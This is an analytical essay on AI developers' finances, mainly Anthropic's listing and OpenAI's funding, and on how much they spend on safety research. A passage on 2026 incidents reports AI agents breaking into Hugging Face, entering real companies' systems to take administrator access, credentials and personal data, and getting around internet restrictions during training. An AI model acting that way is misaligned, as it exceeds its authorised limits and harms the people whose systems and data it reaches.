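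OpenAI is on course to use up $45 billion in 2026, and at that rate $130 billion would last almost three years. But if its $750 billion in commitments fell due evenly across 2027 to 2030, it would owe almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current annualised revenue. It therefore needs very fast growth, much more outside money, or suppliers willing to change the terms.

### Can money buy time for safety?

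Anthropic, at least, can afford to wait. After the listing, it could pay everything due in the first year with no revenue and still have about $180 billion for salaries and later bills. Delaying a new model would cost far less than that, because customers would keep paying for the old ones. In September, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well (Moran). Money also pays for research that may take years to become useful.

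But Anthropic's rivals are raising money too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its own listing in June, and Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. If two rivals each get $100 billion, neither gets further ahead of the other, so the leader has no more room to be careful than before.

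Investors also expect growth. The listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualised revenue, which makes sense only if revenue grows many times over. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus for thezvi, describes the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet Anthropic admits in the prospectus that this process could produce new models too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The growth investors expect may therefore depend on one of the riskiest things the company could do.

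### What investors asked of OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case of investors attaching conditions to their money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 set up a company that capped investors' profits at a fixed multiple of their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

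OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business but dropped the idea in May 2025, after public objections and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors can weigh a public purpose against profit. Investors got shares without a limit on profits. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the business and the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general also secured terms that require directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions, and that allow a safety committee to halt the release of a model.

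Investors therefore got the change that mattered most to their returns by making their money conditional on it rather than by outvoting anyone. Public officials, not investors, insisted on safety terms. The new structure doesn't seem to prevent delays, since OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in 2026, though it still had more than $130 billion at the time and could afford to.

### Why Anthropic changed its promise to pause

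Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic was to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the first version never explicitly stated the promise to pause, and that it let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with vaguer thresholds, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

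*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that each of these steps came at a higher valuation. That is weak evidence that investors caused them, because Anthropic's valuation kept rising throughout the period, so any change to the policy, stricter or looser, would have come at a higher valuation.

Competition seems a better explanation. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and the new condition refers to competitors rather than revenue. But capital and competition are hard to separate, because investors' money keeps so many rivals close behind. Anthropic promised less in 2026 than in 2023 despite being far richer, which counts against the idea that wealth alone makes a developer more willing to stop.

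### Who can hold Anthropic to its word?

Anthropic has tried to protect its decisions from shareholders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and Asianet Newsable, its main classes of shares divide power as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company run by the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% on general matters |
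| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Amazon, Google and the buyers in the private sale | None |

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this form permits directors to act in the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. It set up the trust, whose trustees are meant to be independent, to provide that accountability. It has also told shareholders that its decisions may conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*), so those who lose money because of a delay will find it harder to claim they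 weren't warned.

There are reasons to doubt how much this protects safety. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee has two members, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The founders would also lose a lot if the share price fell. Each holds more than 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price, though they have pledged to give away most of their wealth. A critical forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, suggests that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

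The more basic limit is that votes don't affect contracts. The founders can outvote every public shareholder, but they still have to pay Amazon.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote. In the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic commits to letting in outside evaluators but says that slowing down has to happen across the industry. If a rival refuses to slow down, it is hard to see how Anthropic could stand by both Amodei's promise and the prospectus. In making the promise, Amodei also didn't say what evidence would make Anthropic stop, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has kept its word. The founders' votes and the company's cash make it possible to keep the promise. If Anthropic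 held back a profitable model while a rival released a similar one, that would be good evidence that the founders mean it.

### When investors pull back

Shares in AI companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, fell in the autumn of 2026 as investors worried about how much companies were spending and when it would pay off. Anthropic had hoped to list at $2 trillion but settled for $1.5 trillion. Its shares opened at $111.50, later fell below the $83 offer price, and had recovered to about $121 in early December. When news of OpenAI's missed targets came out, SoftBank's shares dropped sharply and the South Korean market also fell, according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. Investors had become nervous and more selective, but this was hardly a crash, since a company could still raise $107 billion.

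A real crash could be far larger. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in *The Economist* that a fall in share prices on the scale of the dot-com crash would wipe out more than $20 trillion of American households' wealth. In January 2026 the Fund modelled a moderate fall in AI shares and found that it would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. In either case developers would lose customers as well as investors. Neither estimate covers the effects on AI safety.

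The telecoms bust of 2001 suggests how companies behave when funding dries up. Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, much as AI suppliers now finance developers. When those customers failed, Lucent lost both the sales and the loans. Its revenue fell from roughly $21 billion in 2001 to $8.5 billion in 2003. Research and development spending fell from roughly $3.5 billion to $1.5 billion, so its share of revenue hardly changed. If AI companies cut safety spending in the same way, they could truthfully say they had protected its share of revenue, even though they were doing far less safety work.

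The comparison is imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI each have more than $100 billion to draw on, and Anthropic's customers still want more compute than it can supply. Fibre lasts for decades, so cheap leftover capacity helped internet companies for years, but AI chips become outdated much sooner. Lucent's research was mostly meant to lead to products, so we can learn little from it about research that customers may never pay for.

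### What would a developer cut first?

A developer short of money would first cut whatever it can stop paying for quickly. It can end free access to its models within days and drop some compute within months. Anthropic's SpaceX contract began at $1.25 billion a month (SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison, 2026) and will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). Leaving it would then save about $37 billion a year. A developer can also delay new chip orders. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon and Google would be among the last to be cut, because it would have to renegotiate them or default.

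Staff and long-term research come somewhere in the middle, and this is where safety is most exposed. In December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees in a memo that most projects should aim to pay off within about six months. He said OpenAI was going to be a public company and would face closer scrutiny of its business results. Reports of the memo don't mention safety research, so it may be exempt. But six months is a short time for research into risks from models that don't exist yet, and exploratory capability research would also struggle to meet that deadline.

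### Would a crash slow capability more than safety?

The effect on safety depends a lot on whether the developer can cancel its compute contracts. Suppose it spends $100 billion a year and has to save $20 billion. Its budget has three parts: $70 billion for compute it must pay for, $15 billion for compute it can cancel, and $15 billion for staff and outside testing. If suppliers enforce their contracts, it cancels the $15 billion of compute and takes the other $5 billion from staff and testing. If suppliers let it out of some contracts, it can take the whole $20 billion from compute. The table assumes that capability research depends equally on compute and people, that safety research depends 20 percent on compute and 80 percent on people, and that the developer spreads each cut evenly.

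| Change after saving $20 billion | Contracts hold | Suppliers release it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | −18% | −24% |
| Staff and outside testing | −33% | none |
| Capability research effort | −26% | −13% |
| Safety research effort | −30% | −5% |

These invented numbers illustrate why relying mostly on staff protects safety work in a chip shortage but not in a cash shortage when compute contracts are fixed. In the second case, staff are one of the few costs the developer can cut.

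Managers would probably cut safety research more than other work, because it brings in little revenue and cutting it may do no visible damage for years. A developer close to failure also has less reason to be careful. If it has three months of money left and a new model needs six months of testing, shareholders lose everything if it waits. Releasing the model early might save the company, and if the model caused a disaster, most of the harm would fall on other people. Anthropic says in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may not be able to cover such a disaster.

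Over a longer period, there are good reasons to expect a loss of investment to help safety. Developers couldn't keep adding compute at the recent rate without outside money, so capability progress would probably slow. A crash would slow every developer that relies on investors, which would reduce the pressure to keep up, although Google could still pay for a good deal of compute from its other businesses. Some safety work would continue because business customers want reliable models and the law requires some precautions.

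If investors left, a developer could lay off researchers within weeks, but chips it had already ordered would keep arriving for a year or more. A crash would therefore probably hurt safety work before it did much to slow capability progress. A short crash could be worse for safety than a long one, since safety teams might break up before compute growth slowed at all.

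## How much do developers spend on safety, and what changes it?

Anthropic provides the most detailed public figure, estimating that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. The evidence for OpenAI and Google DeepMind is rougher, consisting of old headcounts, lists of publications and a 2023 pledge. Security incidents changed developers' behaviour in 2026 more visibly than any budget did, leading both OpenAI and Anthropic to stop some training for weeks.

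### Anthropic's 6 percent

The estimate appeared in September 2026 in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers 13 to 20 July and counts work such as alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (studying how models work inside) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). For research by AI agents, safety's share was 12 percent. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic considers both figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

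The estimate relies on what Gan calls best-effort labels for a single week, and one large training run could change it. Suppose safety uses 6 of a developer's 100 units of research compute and a training run uses 30. When the run ends and its chips are switched to serving customers, safety's share of the remaining 70 units rises to 8.6 percent, although the developer is doing no more safety work than before.

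If the compute used by AI agents is part of the same total, it can't be more than half of it, because 12 percent of half is the whole 6 percent that went to safety. If agents used a quarter of the research compute, safety's share of the rest was only 4 percent. Large training runs may explain why safety's share is lower outside the agents' work, because they use a lot of compute and count as capability work.

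In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6.6 billion on compute for everything except serving paying customers. Six percent of that would be about $390 million, or 2.4 percent of revenue. The true amount is probably lower because the $6.6 billion includes compute for free users and internal use. July may also not have been typical, and the calculation leaves out salaries, which could be a large part of the cost of safety work.

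Safety may well account for a larger share of a developer's staff than of its compute, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. If the average safety researcher used half as much compute as the average capability researcher, a developer that devoted 6 percent of its compute to safety would have about 11 percent of its researchers working on it.

Anthropic's figures of 6 to 12 percent are shares of its research compute, and they cover safety research in general. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported them as the share of Anthropic's computing resources that went to safety monitoring. Six percent of research compute would be at most about 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute.

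### Papers and people

Outsiders can also estimate how much of developers' published research is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* collected the titles of research outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and used a Gemini model to estimate the probability that each output was about safety. It then rounded each probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to show how safety's share changed over time at each company.

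A title can be a poor guide to a paper's content, and the samples are small. *safety blogs*, another version of the study, reports samples of 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. OpenAI therefore has about six posts a year, and reclassifying one would change that year's share by roughly 17 percentage points.

DeepMind's papers come from a research index, while the other two companies choose which work to feature on their websites. The study therefore warns against reading much into the difference between DeepMind and the others, and says DeepMind's share better reflects how its researchers spend their time. Publications also exclude safety work that companies keep secret, which may include some of the most important security work.

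Counts of safety staff depend on whom they include. In 2024 Rohin Shah, a leader of DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI, said that any number from 30 to 50 was a defensible size for his team. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 16 people at the company still worked on the long-term risks of advanced AI, down from about 30. Both counts are too old to show current staffing, and they leave out people who work on everyday misuse, security or product reliability.

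### Where does safety work end?

Much safety work also makes models more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human preferences partly as a safety technique, and it later helped make chatbots popular. A better test for deception can reveal why a model fails at long tasks, and a model trained in a more secure environment can learn to solve problems honestly.

A developer's safety share can depend more on how it counts this shared work than on how much it spends. Suppose 6 percent of its research compute goes to work that is clearly about safety and another 10 percent to work that serves safety and capability equally. The safety share is 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 11 percent if the developer splits the shared work evenly, and 16 percent if it counts all of it as safety.

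Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of capability research for rules that would limit how much compute developers can use to improve their models. They want a definition that developers can't evade by relabelling their work and that experts can apply without much disagreement. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. These choices make sense for slowing AI development, but using the same definition to measure safety spending would underestimate it, because much safety work needs little compute or overlaps with capability research.

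A developer's safety share also depends on whether it includes the compute used to protect models already in use. Developers run classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers for signs of misuse, every time a customer sends a message. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a developer's accounts, with 64 percent of compute in capability research, 4 percent in other research and 4 percent in safeguard classifiers. If the other research is treated as safety research, safety's share of research compute is 5.9 percent, almost the same as Anthropic's estimate. Adding the classifiers to both safety and the total raises the share to 11 percent.

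*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that developers regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors check the reports. Anthropic, at least, doesn't seem to keep accounts that would make this easy. It says in its registration statement that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

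### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment for this work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it referred only to the compute the company had in 2023. The table shows what share of its total compute would go to safety under two readings of the pledge, assuming the total triples every year.

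| Years after the pledge | OpenAI spreads the 20% evenly, using 5% of the 2023 stock each year | OpenAI gives the team 20% of the 2023 stock throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

After two years the stock is nine times as large, so 5 percent of the original is about 0.6 percent of the new total. OpenAI's capacity grew at close to this rate, about 9.5-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received, in which case the pledge was for more compute.

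Even so, OpenAI seems not to have kept its promise. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said OpenAI never made clear how it would calculate the 20 percent.

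The team was short of compute while OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly, so an industry-wide chip shortage can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI could have kept a promise based on its 2023 stock of chips by using a small part of what it added later, but it apparently preferred to use those chips for other things. Safety researchers elsewhere in the company may have used some of them, but the reports about the team don't show how many.

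### What incidents changed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that the tests lasted about 10 to 34 hours and that the models entered the systems after an outside testing environment accidentally allowed internet access. One model gained administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

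The table shows how both developers responded to these and later events. Its sources are The Indian Express and Anthropic's August post about its safety changes. For OpenAI, they are Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, all from 2026.

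| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Date or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier RL environments | Several weeks in summer |
| Anthropic | Initial training of a new model, to improve protection against theft | More than a month |
| OpenAI | RL training meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
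| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Announced by 25 September, with no end date |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved by 28 September |

The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Work on the series probably resumed later, since Gray Swan's tests of cheating included a model called GPT-6.2 Astra.

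The cost of a pause depends mostly on whether the research chips sit idle. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a month on research compute, roughly as much as Anthropic did in early 2026, and gives 6 percent of it to safety. If a two-week pause leaves 30 percent of the research chips idle, it costs about $150 million, or a fifth of what the developer spends on safety compute in a year. If researchers use those chips for other experiments, the direct cost is close to zero, but the new model is still late. Customers may then choose a rival's model, which could cost the developer much more than idle chips would.

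Very little of this would appear as safety spending. The developer's costs stay the same during a pause, and safety's share of research compute rises only if safety researchers use the chips freed by the pause or the developer stops counting idle chips. Anthropic describes this kind of pacing within a company as decisions that "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". A developer that often makes such decisions could do more for safety than one with a larger research budget, but look worse on the usual measures of safety spending.

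Incidents almost certainly caused most of these pauses, judging by the companies' own accounts. It is much less clear whether the incidents also led to lasting increases in safety budgets. Anthropic's sample week ended ten days before it disclosed its incidents, so the 6 percent figure probably doesn't reflect its response. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and a second week measured the same way would be a useful comparison. It also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

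### When customers' losses pay for safety

Developers also have a commercial reason to spend on safety, because businesses lose money when a model gives dangerous advice or insults their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how strong this incentive is. In the paper's setup, one developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides whether to add its own safety training, and the firms compete for customers.

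A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of useful safety data behind the model, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and b and β determine how quickly accidents become cheaper as n grows. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the avoidable cost of accidents.

In the main version of the model, only the firms pay for accidents. The developer still benefits from preventing them, because firms will pay more for safer AI, but it gets only part of the gain. Suppose extra safety training costs the developer $3 million and saves a firm $5 million. If they split that saving equally through the fee, the developer earns an extra $2.5 million, so it loses $500,000 overall, even though the training would leave the two of them $2 million better off together. Tsoy finds that the developer may therefore invest too little in safety.

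Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of each firm's gain is another firm's loss. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, but a strict minimum reduces profits and might slow adoption or drive a developer out of the market.

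A simplified version of the model shows how a shock might change this spending. Suppose one company uses its AI model a fixed amount, pays for all the accidents it causes and chooses the amount of safety data that minimises its total cost. With β at 0.5, doubling its use of the AI model raises the cost-minimising safety investment by 59 percent. If revenue also doubles, the share of revenue spent on safety falls by about a fifth. If safety training instead becomes twice as expensive, perhaps because of a chip shortage, the company buys 37 percent less of it but spends 26 percent more money.

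Tsoy restricts the model to fairly minor failures and excludes catastrophic risks. This is a serious limit because a disaster could harm people who have no contract with the developer and so cannot pay it to prevent the harm.

Some customers would also rather have weaker safeguards. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, several times what it probably spent on compute for safety research. Some of those violations may have had nothing to do with safety. But stricter enforcement would reduce Anthropic's revenue, and the company expects the share from these customers to fall as enforcement improves.

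### Who should give up compute for safety?

Gan's allocation model compares taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. It uses the same 18-month scenario as his paper on prizes and starts with his reference split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. A regulator tries to make a catastrophe less likely without reducing the value customers receive over the 18 months by more than 11.5 percent or delaying any stage of progress by more than a year.

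Moving compute from customers to safety could raise safety's share to 14.8 percent and cut customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so customers would lose 1 − √(35.2/45), or 11.5 percent, of that value. The same rule applies to the half of safety progress that needs dedicated compute, so almost tripling safety's compute makes safety research as a whole only about 36 percent faster.

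Each percentage point of compute moved from capability research to safety delays the end of the period by about three days. In Gan's main case, the extra time for safety research outweighs the longer exposure to dangerous systems. A point taken from capability research reduces the danger 25 percent more in that case than a point taken from customers.

But slowing research also delays the service customers will get later. When the period ends, capability research stops, which frees its compute. If customers can use all of it, their share rises to 95 percent, so they lose a lot of service with every month of delay. Taking compute from customers then reduces the danger about a third more per unit of service lost than taking it from capability research. If customers can't use more than the 45 percent they started with, they lose much less from a delay, and taking compute from capability research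 reduces the danger more, again by about a third.

Taking a little more safety compute from customers is as good as taking it from capability research when customers could use 63.5 percent of compute after the period. Above this threshold it is better to take it from customers, and below it from capability research. The table shows how some of these plans change the modelled risk.

| Plan | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
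|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant safety share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers pay, one change of shares | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Customers pay, shares change in twelve steps | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |
| Research pays, customers can't use more than 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

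Doing safety work early lowers the risk from 58 to 51 percent for the same loss of service to customers. What researchers learn at the start protects against nearly all the danger, but that share falls to very little by the end. Each percentage point of compute diverted to safety early on also takes less service from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then.

These risks are all assumptions. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the twelve-step plan lowers it to 14 percent. The main case also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If it continues at full strength, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent.

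The threshold also depends on how compute is split at the start. Once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, slowing it is the better choice however much customers could use later. Anthropic spends at least 73 percent of its compute budget on things other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that it should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the margin is narrow, and the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and safety research, so capability research's share could easily be below 64 percent.

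Gan also tests what happens if the regulator has to fix the shares before it knows how well safety research works. For plans with constant shares, this uncertainty alone adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk at the main service limit. But if safety work might also speed up capability research, the uncertainty could add as much as 5.9 points. Learning how much the two kinds of work overlap could therefore help the regulator more than learning exactly how productive safety research is.

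## Does money for safety follow the risk or the market?

Donors have spent far more on AI safety since 2024, but it is hard to tell whether they are responding to the growing capability of AI systems or the rising value of AI companies. The clearest evidence comes from 2022, when a cryptocurrency exchange and a large safety funder tied to it collapsed, although the risk from AI had not changed. Outside funding matters because it pays for people who can test and criticise AI developers without working for them.

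### Who pays for safety outside the companies?

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. These figures include programmes that bring new people into the field.

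Funders can take years to pay out a commitment. Coefficient Giving recently granted Epoch AI $68 million over three years, which is about $23 million a year if the payments are equal. The $1 billion therefore overstates what safety organisations can spend in 2026.

Other donors are smaller, but some are growing quickly. By rough public estimates, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026. The Swiss foundation Macroscopic Ventures plans to grow from about $30 million to $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, expects to stay at around $30 million. The main funders' totals add up to roughly $500 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though this counts some money twice because funders also give to one another. The developers' own joint fund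 is much smaller. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of just over $5 million for 11 projects.

Governments spend less on AI safety than the largest donor. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best funded of its kind, had about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year. Congress gave the institute's American counterpart, now called CAISI, $10 million in 2024. The European Union's AI Office started that year with €46.5 million, but it also enforces the EU's AI law, so only part of that money pays for safety research. Later budgets may be larger.

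Public money depends on politics rather than the price of AI shares. Britain set up its AI safety institute in 2023, within months of GPT-4's release, which looks like a response to risk. In 2025, while models were improving fast, a new US administration renamed the country's own institute and gave it a remit with less emphasis on safety, a decision that neither risk nor the market explains well.

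### What happened when FTX failed

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety and protection against pandemics. The fund planned to give away $100 million to $1 billion in its first year. It had spent $132 million before it collapsed, according to a Reuters count in The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

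In early November customers rushed to withdraw deposits that FTX had secretly passed to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX couldn't repay everyone and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably not be able to pay many of the grants it had promised.

Some grantees never got the money they expected. Others had been paid but feared they would have to return the money, because US bankruptcy law lets administrators recover some payments that an insolvent company made before it failed. In fraud cases this can cover the previous two years or more. A research group with $1 million of FTX money in the bank therefore couldn't safely use it to hire anyone. Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several projects in the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct donations to where they do the most good), agreed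 in 2023 to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

Reports at the time said FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic, which left about $30 million for all the others. FTX's administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for around $1.3 billion, and the money went to repay FTX's creditors rather than to the safety groups that had lost their grants.

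Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applications from stranded grantees. Open Philanthropy records $753,162 for individuals who had to change their career plans, and it supported organisations separately. But it also paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it worked out how much help the field would need. Its donors were poorer too, since much of Moskovitz's fortune was in Meta shares, which lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022. Nobody seems to have published how much of the lost money other donors replaced.

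OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. The race to build more powerful AI sped up while safety groups were working out whether they could pay their staff.

### The reverse case

In 2026, by contrast, a rise in Anthropic's valuation increased the value of its co-founders' pledged donations more than fivefold. In January each of the seven co-founders was worth about $3.7 billion and had promised to donate 80 percent of it, according to Fortune (2026). Their joint pledge was then worth about $21 billion. At the price of Anthropic's November listing, the same 80 percent was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

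Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund may get another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half, if the board approves, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. The first of these additions could come when the share price reaches about $124.50, up from $83 at the listing. Staff have pledged shares too, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees.

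The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the other large new source. Its stake in the company, including rights to further shares, was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The table separates what these sources have promised from what they are known to have paid. It also draws on UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's estimates, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, and TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

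| Source | Promised, for all causes | Known payments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the listing price | No total published |
| Anthropic's staff | about $23 billion | No total published |
| Anthropic's matching donations | about $53 billion | No total published |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | about $80 billion in shares | First commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers |
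| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases | $41 million in 2025, several hundred million in 2026 |

Very little of the money paid so far has gone to AI safety. Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grants went to 208 community organisations across the US, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In 2026 the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads its AI resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. That programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

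Even a small part of these fortunes would greatly increase funding for AI safety. If a tenth of the $156 billion from Anthropic's staff, matching donations and fund went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide almost $1.6 billion a year, close to the total that donors may commit in 2026. But many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some donors will prefer global health or animal welfare.

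### Can donors who profit from AI pay for its critics?

Suppose a donor has $10 billion, all in AI shares, and gives away 5 percent of it, or $500 million, each year. One of its grantees campaigns for a safety rule that would reduce the value of AI companies by 30 percent. If the campaign succeeds, the donor will have $150 million less to give each year. The donor may support the campaign anyway, but everyone who depends on its grants has a reason to hope that AI companies do well.

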